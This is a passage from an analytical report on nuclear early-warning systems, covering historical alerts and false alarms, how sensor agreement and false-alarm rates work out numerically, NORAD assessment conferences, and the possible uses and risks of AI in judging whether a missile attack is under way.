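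Power escaped this supervision on October 24, when he broadcast an uncoded alert message to his forces over open radio channels. JFK+50's blog post *Missile Crisis Day 9* (2015) describes the broadcast, and historians have usually treated the decision not to use code as Power's own. Kennedy may well have wanted the Soviets to notice the alert, but Power, a general, made the political judgment about how openly to announce it.

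The Soviet Union raised its readiness on October 23, cancelling leave and keeping on troops who were due for release. Burr and Kimball write that it did not raise its readiness as high as the United States did. It had only about 42 missiles that could reach American territory, and Norris thinks the immaturity of this force probably helped to avert war. He argues that the danger grew later, when the two sides had roughly equal forces and watched each other closely. Sensible precautions by one side could then have prompted precautions by the other, until neither could stop.

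### Nixon's secret alert, October 1969

In early October 1969, Richard Nixon secretly told the Pentagon to raise nuclear readiness, although there was no crisis with Moscow and no sign of an attack. The military planned to leave the DEFCON unchanged but stop training flights from October 13, which would free more aircraft for war. The measures would continue until American intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed. Toward the end, SAC sent armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch, less than two years after the crash at Thule.

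Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted the 1969 alert to worry the Soviets enough that they would press North Vietnam for concessions. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, likewise read it as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war. But State Department historians who worked from the classified files concluded that the record "offers no definitive explanation", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). If historians with access to those files could not establish the alert's purpose, Soviet analysts watching bombers and ships had little chance of working it out at the time.

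The alert did not bring Soviet help on Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found it pointless or not credible because there was no crisis to explain it. Fortunately, the Soviets did not look for a more alarming explanation.

### The Middle East war, October 1973

On October 24, 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned Washington that he might send troops to Egypt on his own to enforce a ceasefire with Israel. American intelligence had reported that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, met that night with the defense secretary and a few other officials, and they put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3.

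Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's message a bluff and the response an overreaction. They also write that Nixon, then in the middle of the Watergate scandal, took no part in the decision because he was drunk. Nixon told a press conference on October 26 that he had ordered the alert himself. Historians have mostly rejected his account, but the order would have been valid either way because the defense secretary was in the room.

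The officials meant to send a diplomatic warning, but DEFCON 3 also required crews to bring idle missiles to readiness. During the alert, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were ready, according to the National Security Archive. SAC returned to normal on October 26 and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean on November 17. Burr and Kimball report that the Soviets were disconcerted but did not react. This counts against the strongest version of Norris's argument, since the two sides had reached rough parity by then and no spiral followed. However, the alert was short and at a middling level.

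Israel may have readied nuclear weapons of its own during the same war, but Leitenberg (1995) lists that alert only as an alleged one.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It took place when East-West relations were very poor and the KGB was already running an operation, RYaN, to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack.

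The exercise differed from earlier ones in ways that matched some of the signs the KGB was watching for. Unredacted's *Nate Jones, Able Archer 83*, a guide to a collection of documents on the episode, lists an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights under radio silence, the transfer of commands to an alternate war headquarters, and new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some participants also mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes".

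Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland then went to higher readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the change. His commander asked whether American forces should do the same, and Perroots advised against it because he didn't think the evidence justified a real alert. The exercise ended and the Soviet forces stood down.

A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the officers had made the right choice by instinct, because nobody had told them how anxious Moscow might be. Perroots later wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned afterward. Better intelligence might have given him a reason to hold back, by showing how frightened the Soviets were, but also a reason to raise the readiness of his own forces, by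 showing how much of the Soviet force was ready.

How alarmed the Soviet leaders were is still in dispute. Early in 1984, the acting CIA director, John McMahon, suggested that they might be stirring up fear of war for political gain, as they had before. According to a later article in the CIA's journal, their fears of an American first strike, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane". Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the fear was real or propaganda, and the documents in the collection suggest it was both. The raised readiness of the Soviet air units is better evidence of real concern than anything Soviet officials said, but it cannot show that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike. Perroots's decision was therefore prudent, though it is impossible to know how much danger it averted.

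### Russia in 2022 and signals since

Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto what he called a special regime of combat duty on February 27, 2022, three days after invading Ukraine. The phrase did not match any alert level that Western analysts knew. The next day, his defense minister reported that the nuclear forces' command posts had brought in extra staff. American officials said they saw no significant change in the forces themselves. They left the U.S. alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test to avoid misunderstanding. They could respond this way because they could check Putin's words against what Russian bombers, submarines and missile units were doing.

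Later signals were vaguer still. During fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. In August 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had moved two "nuclear submarines" in response to remarks by the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev. He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. Neither announcement proves that any force changed its readiness.

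### AI and the signs of an attack being prepared

Software could influence an alert decision long before a satellite detects a launch if its output suggested that an enemy was preparing to attack. The 1990 review described an early example, a KGB computer model that was linked to the search for signs of an attack and rated Soviet power against American power using about 40,000 weighted items.

The clearest recent example is a commercial AI platform to support strategic decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus Power has a $200 million Air Force contract for it. The contract shows that the Air Force is paying for such tools, but not that any officer has used one to set a nuclear alert level. Rhombus officials also claim that their system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that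 others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. If true, this is a real benefit, and the kind of help Perroots could have used, but the claim rests on the company's word.

Other uses are still only possibilities. *Left of Launch*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how image recognition might detect when mobile missile launchers move and help direct satellites to watch them.

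Accuracy would be a serious problem. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were correct. Those predictions covered many subjects, so the figure does not measure how well the software would detect an attack. But suppose a system with that accuracy checked for attack preparations once a day for 27 years, and real preparations were present on only one of those days. It would have a 78 percent chance of catching the real case, and it would also raise about 2,200 false alarms. Officers would soon learn to ignore it or have to check every alarm by other means. Even a much more accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because real preparations are so rare.

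Perfect detection would create a different danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks it would be especially destabilizing if AI let states find and continuously track one another's nuclear forces. A government that expects an enemy to find its mobile missiles has more reason to disperse them early in a crisis. The enemy's software would correctly detect this movement, and the enemy's officials would have to judge whether the government was hiding the missiles or preparing to fire them.

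## Detecting a launch

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, as opposed to signs that one is being prepared. It usually starts with a reading from an infrared satellite. This step is almost entirely automated, but people decide in advance how faint a reading the machines should report. A small crew then has very little time to decide whether a particular reading came from a missile.

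### From the rocket motor to the screen

The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). SBIRS replaced the Defense Support Program, a constellation from the 1970s, and the Space Force has retired its last two satellites (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

SBIRS satellites send their readings to relay stations on the ground, which pass them to the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Computers there combine the readings into an event report, and the crew sends it to NORAD, STRATCOM and other users. Much of what outsiders know about this route comes from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained in redacted form. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, describes the instruction.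 STRATCOM may have replaced some of the procedures since, and the software has changed. In September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted a new processing system called FORGE. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that announced it, promised more speed, accuracy and automation but did not mention AI.

Warning data travel over two links at once, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one built to survive an attack. The receiving computers delete the second copy so they don't process the same report twice.

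The satellites can follow a missile easily only while its motor burns. Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England pick it up from about minute ten in Blair's timetable. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so it doesn't need a hot exhaust. This difference is the reason for the dual phenomenology rule. An infrared sensor can mistake solar glare for a rocket motor, but glare doesn't produce the radar echo of an incoming warhead. A radar might mistake a satellite for a warhead, but a satellite coasting in orbit has no exhaust plume.

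Two infrared satellites that see the same plume from different angles do not satisfy the rule, because both rely on heat. STRATCOM wanted this "stereo" coverage for regional warning because it helps computers locate and identify a missile. Some launch areas may not have both infrared and radar coverage. Under the 2011 instruction, an infrared or radar system earned the top rating, green, if it covered at least 75 percent of the area a threat might come from.

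### Setting the threshold and releasing a report

Someone has to decide how strong a signal must be before the system treats it as a possible launch. A low threshold detects dim missile motors but also picks up more glare, auroras and interference. Raising it removes some of this noise but risks missing a real missile. According to STRATCOM's instruction, the balance can be adjusted, but the potential for an anomalous report "can never be eliminated".

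The right balance between speed and false alarms depends on what people will do with the warning. Troops within range of a short-range missile have only minutes to take cover, and if the alarm is false, they lose a little time in a shelter. Regional commanders therefore chose what they call "assured" warning, which gives them faster reports and more false ones. A president deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons needs a much higher standard, and STRATCOM requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes calls this reliance on unambiguous information "misleading if not delusional", because real-world information is normally degraded. The instruction's statement about anomalous reports supports his view.

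Regional and strategic warning use many of the same satellites and ground stations. Hayes fears that a fault or a mistaken report at the regional level could therefore spread quickly to the strategic level. He infers this danger from the system's design, not from a known incident.

People also decide which signatures count as a missile. Analysts build profiles from features such as speed, shape and altitude, and have to update the profiles when a foreign military introduces a new weapon. STRATCOM also sorts the domestic and cooperative launches it knows about in advance by how likely its sensors are to detect them and whether they could trigger a report, so that they don't come as a surprise.

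The final human judgment at this step is whether to report a track as valid. A track is the path that the computers have plotted for a possible missile. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system had to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. One person could do both, so the requirement guarded against an accidental release but not against a wrong conclusion. In a crisis, the site commander could drop the second action to save time.

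The regional rules also gave crews a reason to report when in doubt. A crew that reported a nonexistent missile had made a "false report" and had to send a cancellation, while failing to report a real one was a "mission failure". This makes sense when a report leads soldiers to take cover. The strategic system has a higher standard and may have stricter release rules, but its crews also know that missing a real attack would be far worse than sending a report that NORAD later rejects.

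### What it means when two sensors agree

Even two very accurate sensors can both report an attack that isn't happening. This example uses invented numbers because the real error rates are secret.

Suppose an attack is under way on one in a million occasions. Two sensors each detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1 percent of occasions without an attack. Out of a billion occasions, 1,000 would be real attacks.

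A single sensor would detect 990 of the attacks but also give about a million false alarms. When it gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about one in a thousand.

If the two sensors make their errors independently, both will fire in about 980 of the real attacks. Both will also fire on about 1,000 occasions when there is no attack, because 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent is one in a million. When both fire, the chance of a real attack is therefore 980 out of 1,980, or about 50 percent.

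If a shared fault, perhaps in software that handles data from both sensors, triggers both on one occasion in 10,000, it adds about 100,000 double false alarms to the original 1,000. The 980 real attacks are then among roughly 102,000 double alarms, and the chance that any one alarm is real falls to about 1 percent.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Condition for an alarm | Real attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
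|---|---|---|
| One sensor fires | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two independent sensors fires | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 2% | 50% |
| Both fire, each with a tenth of the false alarms, independent errors | 2% | 99% |
| Both fire, shared fault | 2% | 1% |
| Both fire, each with a tenth of the false alarms, shared fault | 2% | 1% |
| Both fire, shared fault made ten times rarer | 2% | 8% |

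Requiring both sensors to agree doubles the share of attacks missed, from 1 to 2 percent. It also makes an alarm far more likely to be real, but only if the sensors fail independently. With the shared fault in place, cutting each sensor's own false alarms by 90 percent barely changes the chance that an alarm is real. Making the fault ten times rarer raises that chance from 1 to 8 percent, and removing it restores the original 50 percent. Independence therefore matters more than sensor accuracy here, though better sensors become very valuable once the shared fault is gone.

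Unlike the example, a real warning also shows how many missiles there are and where they are going, and a flash of sunlight does not look like 300 launches from known missile fields. The starting odds also change. If officers had good reason to put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand before the warning, two sensors firing would mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack, even with the shared fault. That starting estimate is reasonable if the intelligence behind it is sound, but not if officers are merely tense after days on alert.

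### Where the sensors depend on the same thing

Data from the infrared satellites and the radars eventually reach the same people, partly through the same equipment. Merging equipment can save money and staff, but it increases the dependence on shared systems. In 2016, the Air Force combined the ground systems for three groups of warning satellites, previously in three locations, at one main site and a backup. Los Angeles Air Force Base's *New SBIRS Block 10 ground system achieves operational acceptance* (2016) describes the improved performance and reduced staff. After the merger, a software error at the main site could affect data from all three groups. A backup protects against a fire or a power cut, but it may repeat the error if it runs the same software.

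Adding satellites doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Space Force plans a new warning and tracking network of 154 small satellites, 42 of which were in orbit when Bloomberg obtained an internal report on the program. The report warned of a "high probability of discovering mission-critical defects" only after launch, according to *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* in The Straits Times. A large network can keep working after losing a few satellites, but it is less well protected against a defect shared by every satellite of one design. Using several manufacturers reduces this risk, and the contractors say they are correcting the problems.

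An officer can also get a partly independent check on a warning by comparing data from different points along its route, as SAC's duty officer had to do after the false alerts of June 1980. The comparison can expose an error introduced between those points, but only while the data from each point reaches the officer by a separate route.

### Using machine learning to remove false tracks

Space Force crews follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour. The Space Force put the ratio at about 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). Crews dismiss nearly all of these false alarms before they reach a commander. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it implies about five real events a month, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at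 Buckley. The two counts must be based on different definitions of an event.

The defense company Northrop Grumman developed machine learning software to sort these tracks. It compares dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, with those of earlier real and false tracks. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. If it did the same with the tracks in the Space Force's figures, about 1,300 would remain each month, with 240 false ones for every real one. Crews would have five times as long for each track.

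Software that screens out false tracks becomes more useful as sensors improve. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the trade publication C4ISRNET in early 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If software can dismiss the obvious ones, the military can lower the detection threshold and catch dimmer missiles without overwhelming the crew.

The trial provides limited evidence about how often the software would miss a launch. If real events were as rare in the trial as in daily work, 100,000 tracks would have included about 83. Detecting all 83 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The developers may have included a larger share of real events, which would make the result stronger. But none of those events can have been a large nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one. The software must learn from tests, space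 launches and regional wars, but an attacker might use a new missile or an unusual trajectory.

A miss rate of a few percent would hardly matter in an attack by hundreds of missiles if the misses were independent, because the crew would still see nearly all the missiles. Misses would matter more if the attack were a single missile, or if every missile had the same unfamiliar feature and the software rejected them all.

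Human control therefore depends partly on what the software does with a track it considers false. Stengel said that it would still present such a track to the operator for a decision, while the Space Force described the aim as reducing the number of false events presented to operators. A person can overrule the software if it only marks a track as doubtful, but not if it removes the track, because nobody later in the process would know there was anything to question. The word "critical" in the Pentagon's 2022 promise of human control leaves unclear whether the promise covers such a removal.

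Northrop Grumman planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would enter use that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that it did. The Space Force may have started using it without an announcement, or may have delayed or dropped it.

### Combining the sensors into one picture

The United States already uses rule-based programs, an older kind of AI that follows instructions people wrote, to combine early-warning data from several command centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports this in its summary of a February 2025 workshop, where 30 specialists discussed AI in nuclear command. The participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning as well. They knew of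 no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to use AI in this way.

The workshop's participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI. That is reasonable for software that puts several data streams into one format, but hard to defend for software that judges whether a missile is real. By the workshop's criteria, AI is most useful where the stakes are low and real data are plentiful, and riskiest where the stakes are high and people have little chance to check the output. Judging whether a nuclear attack is under way involves very high stakes, little real data and only a few minutes for checking.

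NORAD tested AI for searching sensor data in 2021, according to FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats*. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that seeks out commercial technology, has asked companies to submit proposals for a more ambitious project by September 24, 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports, and displays new data within five seconds, or ideally two. The software should issue alerts with confidence scores and be able to run with an analyst approving its output, with a person only supervising, or fully automatically.

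The notice mentions neither nuclear warning nor NORAD. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project mainly in missile defense, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Software that works there could still spread to nuclear warning, since the two already share sensors. Combining sensor data helps both, because a faint satellite reading and a faint radar track may together reveal a missile that neither would alone.

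The confidence score is the weak point. In the worked example, software that assumed independent errors would report a 50 percent chance of attack when the correct figure was 1 percent. The software might also treat an intelligence report prompted by a satellite reading as separate evidence. DIU requires the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which would help an analyst notice that two inputs came from the same source. But tracing the sources would use up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

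DIU also favors companies that can generate or use synthetic data. Simulated attacks are probably unavoidable when there are no real ones to learn from, and they let testers try thousands of variations. But they include only what their designers thought of. If the designers use the same simulations to train and test the software, it can score very well and still fail against an attack they did not imagine.

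An enemy could also create a shared fault on purpose, by tampering with the training data or feeding false signals to several sensors at once. The workshop participants thought the risk of poisoned data was still high. Fooling an infrared satellite and a radar separately requires two different methods, timed to match. If one program combines their data before an officer sees either, corrupting that program could be enough.

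## How an attack is assessed and who is called to confer

Once a missile track reaches NORAD, officers there must judge whether it threatens North America and how sure they are. Their assessment largely determines who else hears about it and how soon.

### From a detection to a statement of confidence

In 1985, Air & Space Forces Magazine described what happened when a launch report arrived. NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the National Military Command Center opened a conference with NORAD and SAC. The command director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

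NORAD's commander or a deputy states the level of confidence that the threat is real. If the officers have none, the conference ends. If confidence is medium or high, more senior people are called in.

Several groups inside NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex contributed to this judgment in the 1980s. One telephoned the sensor site to ask whether its report was valid. Others checked whether the object was already in NORAD's catalog of things in orbit, whether the sun was unusually active, and whether intelligence reports could explain the launch.

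The magazine gave one exception to the rule of waiting for a second kind of sensor, which was "early, substantial single-source evidence". Somebody therefore had to judge whether evidence from one source was substantial enough.

The other command posts could check only part of NORAD's work. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main posts: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center and its alternate in Maryland. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on the results. A SAC officer could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine missile against the original data, but not a report of intercontinental missiles based on northern radar data.

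### The three conferences of 1980

In 1980, there were three levels of conference. The counts below cover the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Protective steps | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | To work out what the sensors had picked up | None required by the conference itself | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats |
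| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | To determine the nature of the threat | Early measures to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for takeoff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To bring in the president if the threat persisted | No example, because nobody had ever convened one | 0 |

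SAC took some protective steps without waiting for a conference. On June 3, 1980, its duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines before the Pentagon's duty officer had convened even a missile display conference. SAC started the engines again on June 6, and Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference for that day.

The steps could also continue after a threat had been ruled out. The threat assessment conference on June 3 led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

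The Pentagon's duty officer convened that conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. All the command posts already believed the data were false. A higher conference level therefore didn't always mean that officers were more worried.

A warning could also nearly reach the president without a missile attack conference. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone the president about one warning when he learned that it was a false alarm.

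### What the counts can and cannot show

Duty officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and about two a week on possible threats, so they were well practiced at dismissing harmless events. They held some of the routine conferences because someone was moving or reconfiguring a sensor, not because of a suspicious object.

There were 1,544 routine conferences in all of 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980 alone. Conferences on possible threats also became more frequent, with 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. More sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference may all have contributed, so the figures don't show that the danger was growing at the same rate.

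Hart and Goldwater defined the 147 conferences on possible threats as conferences about detections, but two of the four threat assessment conferences arose from computer faults when sensors had detected nothing. One followed the accidental loading of simulated attack data in November 1979, and the other followed the failure of a chip in June 1980. Dividing four by 147 gives 2.7 percent, but this is therefore not the share of conferences on possible threats that officers passed upward.

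Only the other two began with a real object. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. Counting only these two gives 1.4 percent.

Even that figure doesn't measure how well officers would have recognized an attack, because there were no attacks in those 18 months. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record. The counts do show that the system could sort through a great many harmless events without involving the president, which is valuable.

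The March 1980 case also shows that an accurate detection can still require a difficult assessment. The sensors had correctly detected a missile launch, but officers had to judge where the missile was going. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from that site were not unusual, but that one missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

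Little public information covers later years. Hayes cites 1980s figures showing that routine conferences more than doubled from their late-1970s level and conferences on possible threats rose fourfold. He counts six threat assessment conferences in that longer record. He found no comparable public data for today.

### What is known of today's arrangement

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. Little is public about who joins them or what each one triggers, so one can't assume they match the levels of 1980.

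Under the instruction, a NORAD team determines the characteristics of an attack, compares the reports and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander and the other command centers. NORAD's commander assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their areas. STRATCOM assesses attacks on American spacecraft and takes over if another command can't make its assessment.

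That backup conflicts with Hart and Goldwater's advice to keep the job of judging whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding, because the two jobs involve different considerations and both would be done under enormous pressure. They met no one who disagreed, but admitted there had been little or no formal study of the question.

If NORAD is out of action, STRATCOM's commander might have to advise the president on both whether the attack is real and how to respond. This backup is sensible because the alternative might be no assessment at all. But NORAD's silence might look like a sign of attack, and one fewer independent group of officers would be available to suggest another explanation.

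For a regional warning, the unit that first detects a missile convenes a separate conference. The Missile Warning Center checks the reports, gives participants a "worst case" scenario, and identifies any information it knows to be false. In a conference about nuclear retaliation, a worst-case summary could make weak evidence seem stronger than it is.

### What assessors know that sensors do not

Under the 2011 instruction, a warning notification should give command centers the "who, what, when, and where" of an event, but it doesn't have to include why another country would have attacked. Assessors must consider that themselves, using evidence that infrared satellites and radars don't collect.

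Some of that evidence is political. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. An officer may know that relations are calm, or that another country often tests missiles from the launch site. Odom's remark that the Kuril launches were not unusual is evidence of this kind.

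Assessors can also ask whether the reported attack makes sense. On June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then more, while NORAD's officers saw none. The command posts disbelieved the data because the sensors had detected no missiles, the display followed no logical sequence, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The last two reasons depended on people knowing what an attack should look like and comparing the numbers between posts.

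A telephone call to a radar site can reveal that the site never sent the report on NORAD's screen, but it is less useful if the site did send the report and the report is wrong. In October 1979, the operator could have truthfully confirmed that the radar had picked up something. NORAD's catalog of objects in orbit would have been a better check, because it could show that the "missile" was an old rocket.

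These checks can also lead assessors to dismiss a real attack. An enemy planning a surprise would have good reason to strike when relations seemed calm. A two-missile attack makes little sense as an attempt to destroy the American nuclear force, but it might make sense as an attempt to kill the president. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who were so good at recognizing erroneous data could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of such data. The two men had noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone agreed that the June 3 data were false.

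### What a confidence level leaves out

When an officer gives an assessment such as "medium confidence", the president can benefit from work that he or she has no time to repeat. But those two words combine the sensor readings, the political situation and the officer's own caution, so they could describe strong sensor evidence during a calm period or weak evidence during a crisis.

This can lead someone to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an officer normally puts the chance of an attack at one in 10,000 but raises it to one in 1,000 because of a crisis. A warning then arrives that is 500 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't. The chance of an attack is now about 33 percent, and the officer reports medium confidence.

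The president assumes that the officer's estimate reflects only the sensors, makes the same tenfold adjustment for the crisis that the officer has already made, and puts the chance of an attack at 83 percent. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when a briefing lasts about a minute. The officer could help prevent it by saying which sensors had reported and how much the crisis had affected the estimate.

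### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

If software helps produce the confidence level, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, could affect the officer who states it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The public group came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

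Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested.

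The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the rounds analyzed, including those in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and experience with AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public would follow the AI when it was wrong.

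The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is almost exactly what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. Some of the people counted as not following correct advice may therefore have kept a first answer that was already right. This makes the result weak evidence that nearly half of either group distrusted the AI.

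The finding that cadets resisted wrong advice better is more convincing, though the experiment can't show that military training caused the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

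The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The researchers had randomized whether the advice was correct, so the description of the adviser did not help the cadets judge which advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it usually would be outside the experiment. An officer who sees "high confidence" on a screen could likewise respond sensibly to the label and still be misled.

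### How far the results apply to missile warning

The aircraft task resembles missile warning in that participants had to judge quickly from incomplete information and decide how much to trust an adviser. But they could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a warning officer may have only data that passed through the same computers as the advice.

The advice in the experiment was also often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Software that correctly dismissed false missile tracks for years could therefore make officers less ready for its first serious mistake. The experiment didn't test whether people notice when a machine fails to raise an alarm, which is how such software would miss a real launch.

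Warning officers have more experience than cadets and can consult one another. They also know that a mistake could contribute to a nuclear war, which may make them check more carefully or put them under more stress. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training officers only to distrust machines would not prevent that kind of error.

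The experiment is good evidence that some groups resist wrong advice better than others, but its percentages shouldn't be used to predict how often a NORAD officer would accept a false warning. A better test would put experienced warning crews through realistic conferences, with software that was right for weeks before it failed.

### What AI summaries could add or remove

An AI program could do some of the assessors' checks faster than they can. Agahi suggests using AI to look for unusual sensor readings that point to a fault. On June 3, 1980, a fairly simple program could have reported within seconds that SAC's display showed missiles while the sensors showed none, giving officers more time to look for the cause.

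A summary could also remove the clues that people need. The command posts disbelieved the June 3 data partly because their numbers differed. If a program had combined those numbers into a single account and sent it to every post, the officers would have agreed because they were reading the same text. A well-written summary could also make random numbers seem like a coherent attack.

The Defense Innovation Unit's request for software to combine sensor data shows how difficult it will be to express uncertainty. The software must provide "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects, even when the data are degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). This could mean that the software should send a notification only when confidence is high. But if developers read it as requiring high confidence whatever the quality of the data,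 they could hide uncertainty that an assessor needs to know about.

Military Times reported that the Pentagon also hopes the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Such patterns might help crews recognize a new kind of attack, but an officer with a few minutes may be unable to check them. A similar program supporting a nuclear warning conference would be safer if it listed the evidence for and against an attack separately, identified missing data and left officers free to telephone the sensor site.

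The same request calls for connections that let the software drive automated command systems. In nuclear warning, a similar connection could raise the conference level whenever a confidence score passed a threshold. There is no public evidence that the United States plans to do this. Such a connection would save time, but the people who chose the threshold months or years earlier would have decided whom to call, instead of the duty officer.

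## At which step false alarms were stopped

In every documented false alarm, someone rejected the warning before a leader ordered a nuclear strike. Most were duty officers still assessing the warning or conferring about it. How reassuring this is depends on what failed each time, how far the alarm travelled, who stopped it and on what evidence, and what actions commanders had already started.

### The moon and an unexplained radar track

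On October 5, 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computer reported a Soviet missile attack to NORAD. The political scientist Nathan Orlando discusses the case in "Salvific User Error" (IISS's *Survival*, 2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, Orlando writes that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9 percent, and that the radar station identified the moon as the cause before NORAD had told the president. The computer's designers had evidently not allowed for the moon, so the 99.9 percent figure was very weak evidence of an attack.

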